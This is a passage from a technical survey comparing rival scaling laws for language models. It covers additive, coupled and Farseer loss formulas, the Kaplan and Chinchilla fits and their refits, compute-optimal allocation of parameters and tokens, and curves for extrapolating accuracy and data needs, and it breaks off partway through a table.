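For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the additive law gives 1.75 + 0.44 + 0.45 = 2.64. The coupled law gives 1.14 + (1.43 + 2.30)^0.31 = 1.14 + 1.50, which is also 2.64. The table continues the calculation at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Additive law | Coupled law | Gap |
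|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 million | 1.2 × 10^19 | 3.04 | 3.05 | −0.01 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.00 |
| 3.2 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.36 | 2.32 | 0.04 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.17 | 2.07 | 0.10 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.95 | 1.72 | 0.23 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.85 | 1.51 | 0.34 |

The gap between the two predicted losses is negligible in the middle of the grid and grows steadily beyond it. At 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1,000 times the compute of the largest run in the grid, the gap is 0.23, or 12% of the additive form's prediction. It would eventually approach 0.61, the difference between the two forms' loss floors.

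The additive law predicts a loss of 1.95 for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. The coupled law predicts the same loss for a model with about 20 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens, which is the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Training the smaller model takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^24, or about 25 times less compute. For a loss of 2.17, the two laws' compute estimates differ by a factor of only 2.6.

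Rounding in the fitted constants limits the precision of these figures. If the coupled law's data exponent were 0.635 rather than 0.63, its predicted loss would change by about 0.03 even in the middle of the grid, and an error of that size would change the factor of 25 to about 17 or 36. The rounded constants still reproduce the measured errors on the far runs well. For a model with 5.8 billion parameters at 10^22 FLOP, the additive law predicts a loss of 2.19 and the coupled law predicts 2.08, a gap of about 5%.

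### What the coupling changes

The two laws' predictions differ most for unbalanced runs, such as a small model trained on a lot of data. With the constants above, the additive law predicts that increasing the training data from 20 to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.23 at every model size. The coupled law predicts a reduction of 0.16 for a model with 200 million parameters and 0.32 for one with 2 billion.

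The additive law therefore fits an average benefit of extra data that is too large for small models and too small for large ones. Its errors form a saddle across the grid: they are small in the middle and grow towards the corners, with opposite signs at neighbouring corners. A forecast for a much larger model extrapolates from the corner where both N and D are large.

Runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters would not reveal this disagreement. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows why for a law that adds a separate interaction term to the Chinchilla formula. If the token count D is the same multiple of the parameter count N in every run, the effects of model size, data and their interaction are nearly proportional to one another, so they cannot be separated using the losses. A developer who trained only the 320-million and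 1-billion models in the table above would see the two laws agree to within 0.01.

The opposite approach is to train only unbalanced runs. Videau and colleagues refitted the laws to an "L-shaped" set, which contained the smallest models trained on many different amounts of data and larger models trained on very little. This used about a tenth of the fitting compute on the Farseer grid and about a fifth on SK-Grid. The coupled law's error on the far SK-Grid runs rose from 0.70% to 1.15%, while the additive law's rose from 5.17% to 14.63%. The additive law is much more sensitive to the choice of runs, as expected if it averages over an effect that varies across the grid.

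### Why the floor moves with the formula

| Runs fitted | Floor, additive law | Floor, coupled law |
|---|---|---|
| SK-Grid, full | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| SK-Grid, L-shaped set | 2.16 | 1.18 |
| Farseer grid, full | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Farseer grid, L-shaped set | 0.59 | 0.05 |

(The losses on the two grids are on different scales, so a floor on one is not comparable with a floor on the other.)

The coupled law has a lower floor in every row because its other terms shrink more slowly. Near the middle of SK-Grid, at 20 tokens per parameter, ten times the compute cuts the additive law's excess loss by about 31% and the coupled law's by about 21%. But the coupled law starts from a larger excess, 1.50 instead of 0.89, so the two predicted losses fall at nearly the same rate. Here the change of formula produces the same trade-off between floor and exponent as in the constructed example.

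Raising the sum of the size and data terms to an outer exponent k below 1 makes it shrink more slowly at large scale, and the predicted loss curve bends gradually. The additive law can reproduce that bend only with a higher constant term. On the Farseer grid, the coupled law accounts for nearly all of the bend through k and almost none through the constant term.

Videau and colleagues do not take the value of 0.03 to mean that the loss floor vanishes, because none of these runs is large enough for its loss to level off. The value is also close to 0, the lowest their search allowed.

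A fitted floor can also be too high. The additive fit to the L-shaped set puts the irreducible loss at 2.16. The coupled law predicts losses of about 2.1 for the three far SK-Grid runs, with an average error of less than 1%, so those runs have already fallen below the additive floor.

Much of the additive law's error seems to come from the floor. In an appendix, Videau and colleagues remove this constant from the fit by subtracting the losses of paired runs, where one run has at least as many parameters and tokens as the other and a lower loss. The floor cancels because it is the same for both runs. They fit the remaining constants to these differences, then set the floor to the median of the loss that the fitted terms leave unexplained. On the far SK-Grid runs, this lowered the additive law's error from 5.17% to 3.67%, still far above the coupled law's error. On the far Farseer runs, it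 lowered the error from 2.46% to 0.79%, below the coupled law's error with either method.

The far Farseer runs thus give little reason to prefer the coupled law. With the standard fit, the laws' errors of 2.46% and 2.31% differ by less than the spread between repeated fits, and with the pairwise fit the additive law does better. The two laws can still predict quite different losses. For a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the rounded constants put the coupled law's prediction about 7% below the additive law's. Rounding could explain some of that difference, but the additive law probably overestimated the losses of the largest of these runs, while the coupled law underestimated them.

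The same sensitivity appears in models that process images as well as text. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) refitted its scaling laws with a range of assumed loss floors and found that lowering the floor lowered every fitted exponent. Even when the text floor was nearly zero, the exponent for the multimodal loss (0.144) was still about twice the exponent for text (0.073). The exponents themselves, and the scale at which one design would overtake another, depended much more on the assumed floor than this comparison did.

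### The nine-constant Farseer law

The Farseer law goes further than the coupled law in letting model size affect the benefit of data. For a model of a given size, it says that

L = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

U(N) is the loss the model would reach with unlimited data, B(N) is the size of the data penalty, and A(N) is how quickly more data reduces that penalty. Each has the form exp(a·N^c + b) with its own three constants, for nine in total.

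Li, Zheng and colleagues fit A, B and U(N) in stages. For each model size, they subtract the loss with √2 times the data from the loss with the original amount. This cancels U(N), and the differences should fall on a straight line when plotted against D on log-log axes. Fitting that line gives A and B for that size. They then fit smooth curves to the values of A and B across model sizes, subtract the data penalty from the measured losses, and fit U(N) to what remains.

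In the Farseer paper's own tests, the Farseer law had an average error of 0.50% across six runs outside the grid used for fitting, while the additive law had an average error of 2.68%. One of these runs was of a model with 25.1 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest fitted model, and the Farseer law's predicted loss was off by 0.47%.

Videau and colleagues obtained much worse results for the same law. Even within the range of the fitted runs, its error on the Farseer grid was 1.73%, compared with 0.77% for the additive law. This suggests a problem with the fitting rather than the formula, since nine well-chosen constants should match the runs at least as closely as five. Li, Zheng and colleagues had also found the law hard to fit. When they fitted all nine constants at once, with more than 30,000 starting points, the errors were about ten times those of their staged method.

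Videau and colleagues fitted all nine constants at once because the staged method needs several evenly spaced amounts of data for each model size, which the L-shaped sets do not provide. They also tried the staged method in their own tests and found no significant improvement in most of them. The two papers used different held-out runs and fitted different subsets of the grid, so neither result rules out the other. If a formula is accurate only when fitted in a particular way, a forecaster who judges it by its best results will underestimate the risk of using it.

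A separate test on computer code supports the Farseer law. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted it and the additive law to 117 models trained on code. (Two of them, Houyi Li and Wenzhen Zheng, also worked on the original Farseer paper.) The average errors on the fitted runs were close, at 0.82% for the Farseer law and 1.03% for the additive law. They then trained three models with 5.36 × 10^21 FLOP each, about twice the compute of the largest fitted run:

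| Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Farseer law | Additive law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2568 | 0.2593 (+0.9%) | 0.2657 (+3.5%) |
| 150 | 0.2538 | 0.2535 (−0.1%) | 0.2623 (+3.4%) |
| 424 | 0.2585 | 0.2558 (−1.0%) | 0.2629 (+1.7%) |

The additive law predicted too high a loss every time. Its floor is 0.2193, so an error of 3.4% in the total loss is about a quarter of the measured loss above the floor. According to the law's exponents, reaching the middle run's loss should have taken about 3.3 times as much compute as the run used. Here the disagreement was already substantial after a small extrapolation.

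The Farseer law has no floor in these fits, because U(N), its predicted loss with unlimited data, falls towards zero as models grow. With the constants that Li, Zheng and colleagues published for ordinary text, U(N) is about 0.45 bits per character for 1 billion parameters, 0.20 for 100 billion and 0.10 for 1 trillion. Luo and colleagues suggest that scaling code models may therefore have no theoretical ceiling. That seems too strong, since their largest models were far below the scale at which a floor would be visible.

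### Runs on which the laws agree

The coupled law loses almost all of its advantage on the original Chinchilla runs. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to 245 of these runs, with models of 57 million to 16.2 billion parameters, and both had an R² of 0.993.

| Average error (%) | Additive law | Coupled law |
|---|---|---|
| Within range | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Largest models | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Most data | 0.63 | 0.51 |

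The fitted floors were also close, at 1.91 for the additive law and 1.85 for the coupled law, because the coupled law was nearly additive at k = 0.77. This set had no far runs, so it cannot be used to test whether the two laws' predictions diverge at greater distances.

The weaker coupling may be due to how the models were tuned. Videau and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size of each SK-Grid run by a rule based on its model size and amount of data. They suggest that differences from the Chinchilla training recipe partly explain the different results, since poor tuning can weaken the apparent interaction between model size and data. They did not test this by training the same grid with both recipes.

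Other recent work has mostly found strong coupling. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* estimated k at about 0.41 on its own runs, and the coupled law predicted the losses of held-out 1.7-billion-parameter models more accurately than the additive law. *ArchSpace* (2026) fitted both laws to two series of models, based on the Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 designs, and found k values of 0.51 and 0.40. The coupled law again matched the measured losses more closely. An additive fit to modern runs is therefore worth checking for coupling before extrapolating from it, even if its R² is high.

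### The published Kaplan and Chinchilla curves

The best-known rival forecasts come from the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues. Kaplan's law is approximately L = 26.4·C^(−0.05), where L is loss and C is compute in FLOP. Hoffmann's constants give approximately L = 1.69 + 1,071·C^(−0.154) if model size and the number of training tokens are compute-optimal.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
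|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.96 | 2.99 |
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.60 |
| 10^21 | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^23 | 1.87 | 2.01 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 |

From 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, the curves stay within about 2% of each other and cross twice. By 10^24 FLOP, Kaplan's prediction is 13% lower than Hoffmann's. Above about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's curve predicts losses below 1.69, the floor for any model under Hoffmann's Chinchilla law.

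Kaplan's law has no floor, which probably explains much of the difference between the exponents of 0.05 and 0.154. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that leaving out the floor can easily make a fitted exponent less than half its correct value.

The table is much weaker evidence about the choice of formula than the SK-Grid comparison, because the two teams fitted different runs. They trained on different datasets and split the text into tokens differently, so a loss of 2.1 per token does not mean quite the same thing in both columns. Li, Zheng and colleagues measure loss per character partly for this reason. The close agreement between the columns from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP may therefore be partly a coincidence.

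The constants are also uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla runs in 2024 and found that Hoffmann's published constants fitted them poorly. Videau and colleagues' additive fit to the same runs has a loss floor of 1.91 instead of Hoffmann's 1.69, which would move the Chinchilla curve further from Kaplan's at large scale.

Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding layer, the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers, from their parameter counts, while Hoffmann and colleagues generally included it. Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted the Farseer law to the same runs using each count. Within the range of the data, both versions fitted well. But for the model with 25.1 billion parameters, the version that included the embedding layer had an error of 0.029, more than four times that of the version without it.

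## How far apart are the recommended model sizes and amounts of data?

Developers also use scaling laws to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Two laws fitted to the same runs can recommend very different splits. On the Farseer grid, the best ratio at 2 × 10^25 FLOP is about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive law and 20 to 40 under the coupled law. Other published disagreements come from rounding, a search that stopped too early or a shortcut in the fitting, not from the formula. The loss changes slowly around the best ratio, which makes that ratio hard to measure but also limits how much a wrong ratio raises the loss.

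### From a law to an allocation

For a fixed budget C, a model with N parameters can train on D = C/(6N) tokens. Under the additive law its loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and increases the third. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, so that its derivative with respect to ln N is zero:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives the result that Hoffmann and colleagues used:

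N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The best number of tokens, D_opt, grows with compute C as C^(α/(α+β)), and the number of tokens per parameter changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). This ratio does not depend on the floor E. It rises with compute if α is larger than β, falls if β is larger, and stays constant if they are equal.

Small differences in the exponents matter because they act over several orders of magnitude. Suppose several fits agree that the best use of 10^21 FLOP is a model with 2.9 billion parameters and 58 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. At 10^24 FLOP they recommend:

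| Fitted exponents | N_opt grows as | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.28, β = 0.34 | C^0.55 | 128 billion | 1.3 trillion | 10 |
| α = β = 0.31 | C^0.50 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 |
| α = 0.34, β = 0.28 | C^0.45 | 65 billion | 2.6 trillion | 39 |
| Kaplan's estimate | C^0.73 | 447 billion | 0.37 trillion | 0.8 |

Moving each exponent by 0.03 doubles or halves the recommended ratio. The coefficients also affect the ratio. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, raising B alone by 10% increases it by 36% at every budget.

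### Three methods in the Chinchilla paper

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways:

1. They trained each model size for several lengths of time, found which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute, and fitted a power law to those sizes.
2. They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each one. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, took its lowest point as the best size, and fitted a power law to the nine results. This is the IsoFLOP method, because all the runs on one curve use the same number of FLOP.
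3. They fitted the additive law to all the final losses and used the formula above.

The paper's main example was the compute budget of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The table's figures for the second method at that budget are interpolated from the paper's published values.

| Method | N_opt grows as | Parameters at Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter | Tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters |
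|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training curves | C^0.50 | 67 billion | 22 | 21 trillion |
| 2. IsoFLOP | C^0.49 | 61 billion | 25 | 27 trillion |
| 3. Additive law | C^0.46 | 40 billion | 59 | 94 trillion |

The paper describes the three sets of predictions as comparable, and all three imply that Gopher was much too large. But for a trillion-parameter model, the third method recommends more than four times as much data as the first.

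Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same compute. This is strong evidence that 280 billion parameters was too many for that compute, but it doesn't show whether 40 billion would have been better than 70 billion. In a smaller test at 10^21 FLOP, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the recommendation of Hoffmann's first method, beat one with 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's recommendation.

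Hoffmann and colleagues report in an appendix that the frontier of lowest loss against compute is curved, so straight lines fitted to its first, middle and last thirds give different projections. The additive law predicts a curved loss frontier, as does any law with a floor. But they also report that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, which the additive law cannot reproduce because its N_opt is an exact power of C. They conclude that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets, and leave the question to future work.

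They also used this curvature to explain why their third method recommended smaller models. The low-compute runs fitted poorly, so the Huber penalty gave them less weight. They argued that this made the fit follow the flatter part of the frontier, but a later refit found a simpler cause for the smaller recommendations.

### The same law, fitted again

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original runs from a figure in the paper, reading each loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with very little data per parameter and fitted the additive law to the other 240, using the same penalty and starting points as Hoffmann and colleagues. They obtained

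L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The published constants fitted these runs badly for two reasons. First, the paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 in its source files to 0.28 in print, which raises the data penalty by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. Second, Hoffmann's team averaged the error penalties over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

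The allocation formula shows how much each problem mattered at Gopher's budget:

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

Correcting the rounding removes most of the misfit to the losses but leaves most of the error in the allocation, which comes from the early stop. Checking only the quality of the fit would miss this remaining error.

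With the refit, the third method agrees with the other two, so the disagreement within the Chinchilla paper was mainly a fitting error and not a sign that the additive law was wrong. The original confidence interval for the exponent of N_opt, 0.454 to 0.455, was also an artefact of the early stop. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 runs. Their own estimate is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. At 10^26 FLOP, that leaves a range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, even if the additive law is exactly right. (This range reflects sampling error, which is separate from the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found among near-equal fits.)

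### Errors from the IsoFLOP parabola

The IsoFLOP method has become very popular, partly because it requires fitting only parabolas and straight lines. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that it can give the wrong allocation even when the additive law is exactly true and the losses have no noise.

Along an IsoFLOP curve, the size penalty falls as N^(−α) and the data penalty rises as N^β. If α and β differ, the curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other. A parabola is symmetric, so a parabola fitted to this curve has its minimum slightly off the true optimum. If every budget uses the same spread of model sizes around the true optimum, the recommended sizes are all wrong by the same factor, but the fitted exponent is still correct.

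This error is small for exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. The recommended number of tokens was about 5% too low when the models ranged from one sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, and about 0.3% too low when they ranged from half to twice the best size. With exponents of 0.46 and 0.15, the recommendation was about 23% too low. Exponents this unequal are more common in models that handle images or audio as well as text.

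Real experiments add other errors, because the sampled sizes are often not centred on the optimum. Czech and colleagues extracted the IsoFLOP runs from a figure in the Llama 3 paper and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute used for the 405-billion-parameter model. The parabola method gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than the additive law fitted directly to the same runs. At a fixed budget, the recommended model is smaller by the same factor, so it has about 2.6 times as many tokens per parameter. They estimate that this would waste 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

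Unequal exponents explain little of the disagreement between the two methods, since the Llama 3 exponents are nearly equal. In a simulation with the Llama 3 constants and deliberately off-centre sampling, the waste was only 0.2%. The particular runs seem to be the cause, because the two methods nearly agreed after Czech and colleagues removed off-centre and weakly curved IsoFLOP curves. On the Chinchilla runs, similar filtering reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%.

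The proposed remedy is to fit the whole law but search over only two constants, α and β. For any given α and β, the additive law is linear in E, A and B, so least squares, constrained to non-negative values, finds the best E, A and B directly. A fine grid can cover α and β almost exhaustively, which should prevent early stops like the one in the Chinchilla paper. However, this method uses squared errors instead of the Huber penalty, so bad runs have to be removed first.

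Li and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice in their survey, *(Mis)Fitting*. They argue that predicting the loss adds constants and noise, so researchers who only want the best ratio will often do better to fit it directly. Which advice is better depends partly on whether the additive law is right. The 60% error for Llama 3 is relative to the additive law's recommendation, and nobody has measured the true optimum at that scale.

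### The gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla

The largest published disagreement is between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 for N_opt and Hoffmann's 0.46 to 0.50. Differences in formula and fitting don't explain most of it. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of it to the learning-rate schedule, which lowers the learning rate over the course of training. Kaplan's team used one schedule length for every run, so losses recorded partway through were higher than those of runs designed to end there, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

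Li and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Porian and colleagues that reproduced both results by changing the warm-up and decay of the learning rate, which parameters to count, and other training settings. That study fitted its laws to only 16 runs. Li and colleagues also warn that runs may cover too narrow a range of ratios to include the true optimum, and report that similar choices critically affected their own fitted laws.

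### Changing only the formula

Videau and colleagues fitted the additive and coupled laws to the same runs in the same way, so their comparison best isolates the effect of the formula. The coupled law's outer exponent k does not change which model size and amount of data minimize loss for a given compute budget, so both laws have the same allocation formula. The recommendations differ because the fitted values of A, B, α and β differ.

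| Runs fitted | Law | Exponent for tokens per parameter | Ratio at 10^21 FLOP | Ratio at 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer grid | Additive | +0.03 | about 280 | about 380 |
| Farseer grid | Coupled | −0.11 | 60 to 120 | 20 to 40 |
| SK-Grid | Additive | +0.05 | 19 | 30 |
| SK-Grid | Coupled | +0.07 | 38 | 79 |

The paper gives the Farseer exponents and the ratios at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the ratios at 10^21 follow from them. The SK-Grid figures are calculated from rounded constants, and rounding a single exponent could change some of them by more than a third.

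At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the recommended model has about 94 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens under the additive fit to the Farseer grid, and about 330 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens (30 tokens per parameter) under the coupled fit.

Videau and colleagues say this tenfold difference occurs one order of magnitude beyond the data. But the largest run in the grid used 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so the extrapolation distance is about 3.7. They also mention a 100-fold discrepancy "at frontier compute scales" but give no figures for it. If their fitted trends continued, the gap would not reach 100-fold until between 10^29 and 10^32 FLOP, so the tenfold figure is the one to rely on.

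Much of the disagreement already exists within the range of the data. At 10^21 FLOP, the two recommendations differ by a factor of roughly two to five, although both laws fit the losses to within 1% on average. Extrapolation widens the gap because the trends have opposite signs.

To check which trend was right, Videau and colleagues estimated the best ratio without either formula. They fitted two kinds of smooth surface to the measured losses and looked for points where a 1% increase in model size lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data does. Both surfaces gave a falling ratio, with exponents of −0.14 and −0.15. This is good evidence for the coupled law within the grid, but beyond it the surfaces' trends are extrapolations too.

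On SK-Grid, the ratio rises with compute under both laws instead of falling, and the coupled law recommends more data than the additive law instead of less. Refitting to the L-shaped set of runs, which takes less compute, raises the coupled law's exponent from 0.07 to 0.10 and the additive law's from 0.05 to 0.18. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture.

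The nine-constant Farseer law gives a third answer for the Farseer runs. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that 20 tokens per parameter is about right at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, and that the best ratio rises steadily at larger budgets. They note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 used higher ratios, but this is weak support, because developers often train small and medium-sized models on more data than is compute-optimal to get a model that costs less to run. Depending on the formula fitted to these runs, the recommended ratio stays nearly flat, falls or rises as compute grows.

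### What a wrong allocation costs

The additive law also gives the cost of a mistake. At the best allocation, the size and data penalties are in the ratio β to α. If a developer uses the same compute for a model r times the best size, the number of tokens falls by a factor of r, and the excess loss is multiplied by

M = (β·r^(−α) + α·r^β)/(α + β)

If the ratio of tokens to parameters is 10 times too high, the model is about 3.2 times too small and is trained on about 3.2 times too many tokens, so r = 1/√10. The best allocation could have reached the same loss with M^((α+β)/(αβ)) times less compute.

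With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the best use of 10^24 FLOP is to train a model with 96 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.960, which is 0.143 above the floor.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Added loss | Compute used ÷ compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best (18) | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0 | 1 |
| 4 times too high | 48 billion | 3.5 trillion | 0.004 | 1.2 |
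| 10 times too high | 30 billion | 5.5 trillion | 0.012 | 1.6 |
| 10 times too low | 303 billion | 0.55 trillion | 0.012 | 1.6 |
| 100 times too high | 9.6 billion | 17 trillion | 0.050 | 5.4 |
| 100 times too low | 960 billion | 0.17 trillion | 0.052 | 5.7 |

A tenfold error adds only 0.012 nats to the loss, less than the variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between random seeds, but it wastes over a third of the compute. A hundredfold error wastes more than four fifths. Training a model that is too large wastes about as much compute as training one that is too small, but the larger model also takes more compute to run.

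The loss changes little near the best ratio, which helps explain why estimates of that ratio vary so much. Even at 10^21 FLOP, where errors in the ratio raise the loss more, a twofold error changes it by only about 0.004 nats. Noise or a small flaw in the formula can therefore easily shift the apparent optimum by a factor of two.

When model size and data interact, the additive law probably underestimates the compute wasted by a poor ratio of the two, because its errors at the corners of the grid make the predicted loss rise too slowly away from the optimum. With the SK-Grid constants, using a ratio 10 times too high takes 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss under the additive law, and 2.3 times as much under the coupled law. If the ratio is 100 times too high, the factors are 5 and 17.

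In a small direct test, Luo and colleagues compared ratios of tokens to parameters by training code models with 5.36 × 10^21 FLOP each. They expected the best ratio to be about 150 tokens per parameter. The model trained at that ratio reached a significantly lower loss than the one trained at 20, the usual ratio for text.

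## How far apart are predictions of accuracy, and of the data needed to reach a target?

Rival curves for accuracy can disagree widely even when extrapolated less than tenfold beyond the data. In one comparison, four curves fitted to the same image-recognition results had average errors of 3 to 60 percentage points when extended to larger datasets. The curve with the smallest error still overestimated the number of images needed to reach a target fivefold. Forecasts of language models' test scores have had errors of similar size, especially when the small models score close to zero.

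### Why the choice of curve matters more for accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. It starts at 25% for guesses on four-option questions and at about zero for maths problems with open answers. Its ceiling is often a little below 100% because some questions are mislabelled or ambiguous. Between these limits, the curve usually steepens and then flattens. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that where the curve is flat, performance may have levelled off or may not have started its main improvement.

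Two S-shaped curves can agree closely on the data and still flatten at different rates. Suppose both pass through 5% accuracy at 10^21 FLOP and 20% at 10^22. One is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute. In the other, the negative logarithm of accuracy is a power law in compute, −ln P = A·C^(−α). Both rise from 0% towards 100%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Sigmoid | Power law in log accuracy |
|---|---|---|
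| 10^20 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 10^20.5 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 10^21 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10^21.5 | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| 10^22 (largest run) | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10^23 | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| 10^24 | 84.9% | 62.8% |

Within the range of the runs, the curves are never more than a percentage point apart. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 10% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the results could not distinguish the curves. They differ by 12 points with 10 times as much compute as the largest run, and by 22 points with 100 times as much. The sigmoid reaches 80% at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the other curve needs 25 times as much compute, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The sigmoid keeps getting steeper until it reaches 50%, and the other curve only until 37%.

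### Four curves fitted to the same image-recognition results

Mahmood, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, studied a practical version of this problem. A developer has a small set of labelled images and a target score, and must decide how many more images to collect. They compared four curves with three constants each, where n is the number of training images:

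| Curve | Predicted score (%) | As n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | θ₁·n^θ₂ + θ₃ | No limit |
| Arctangent | (200/π)·arctan(θ₁·(π/2)·n + θ₂) + θ₃ | Levels off |
| Logarithmic | θ₁·ln(n + θ₂) + θ₃ | No limit |
| Algebraic root | 100n/(1 + \|θ₁n\|^θ₂)^(1/θ₂) + θ₃ | Levels off |

One of their datasets was ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled photographs. They trained the same network on small subsets, fitted each curve by least squares, and compared its predictions with the accuracy measured after training on larger subsets, up to the full dataset. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

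| Curve | Fitted to 10% of ImageNet | Fitted to 20% | Fitted to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 23.9 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Arctangent | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Logarithmic | 17.2 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Algebraic root | 60.1 | 7.6 | 1.6 |

When fitted to 10% of the data, the arctangent curve gave predictions that were slightly too low on average, while the other three curves gave predictions that were too high. None of the four formulas limits accuracy to 100%, and the algebraic root's error is so large that some of its predictions were almost certainly above that. Each fit used only four measured scores to determine three constants, so a close fit was almost no evidence that the formula was right.

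These extrapolations are short compared with those in the earlier examples. Going from 10% of a dataset to all of it is a factor of ten, and going from 50% is only a factor of two.

The arctangent also had the lowest error on the two other classification datasets, but not on every task. When Mahmood and colleagues fitted the curves to 10% of nuScenes, a set of driving scenes used here for detecting objects in 3D, the logarithmic curve had an error of 0.8 points and the arctangent had an error of 13.4. Each curve had three constants but was fitted to only two measured scores, so infinitely many versions of it could have matched them.

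### How a small miss in accuracy becomes a large miss in data

Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet took about 900,000 images. Curves fitted to 600,000 images mispredicted the accuracy at 900,000 by 1 to 6 percentage points. When Mahmood and colleagues used the same curves to estimate how many images the target required, the estimates were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images, or 13% to 34%. The lowest estimate was about 594,000 images, fewer than the 600,000 already used to fit the curves.

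As with loss and compute, the flatter the curve, the more a small error in the score changes the estimate.

This is also why the curve with the lowest error can give the worst estimate of the data needed. With 10% of ImageNet, the arctangent gave an estimate of about 4.5 million images in the first round of collection, five times what the target needed and over three times the size of the full dataset. For large n, the arctangent's gap to its ceiling shrinks as 1/n. Suppose such a curve is 3.2 points too low at 900,000 images, predicting 63.8%, and reaches 67% at 4.5 million. Its ceiling is then 67.8%. Lowering the whole curve by one more point would put the ceiling at 66.8%, so the curve would never reach the 67% target.

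The root-mean-square error is the same for a prediction that is 3 points too low as for one that is 3 points too high, but the consequences for data collection are very different. A developer who collects too little data because the curve is too high can go back for more, while one whose curve is too low can collect several times too much and can't recover the cost. On CIFAR100, ImageNet and the VOC object-detection dataset, the arctangent sometimes led to collecting up to five times the data needed, and on a nuScenes segmentation task, more than ten times.

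### Optimistic and pessimistic curves

Mahmood and colleagues call a curve optimistic if it underestimates how much data is needed and pessimistic if it overestimates it. Across 21 comparisons, the arctangent was among the two most pessimistic curves 19 times, and the power law never was. They suggest this is because the arctangent, unlike the power law, levels off.

They then simulated data collection over several rounds. In each round, the developer fits a curve, collects the recommended number of images, measures the new score and adds it to the fit. The simulation stops when the score reaches the target or the rounds run out. They interpolated scores between measured points, because retraining the network for every case would have taken too much computation. For each curve, the table gives the lowest ratio of images collected to images needed across a range of ImageNet targets, when the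 simulation starts with 10% of the data.

| Curve | One round | Five rounds | Five rounds, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
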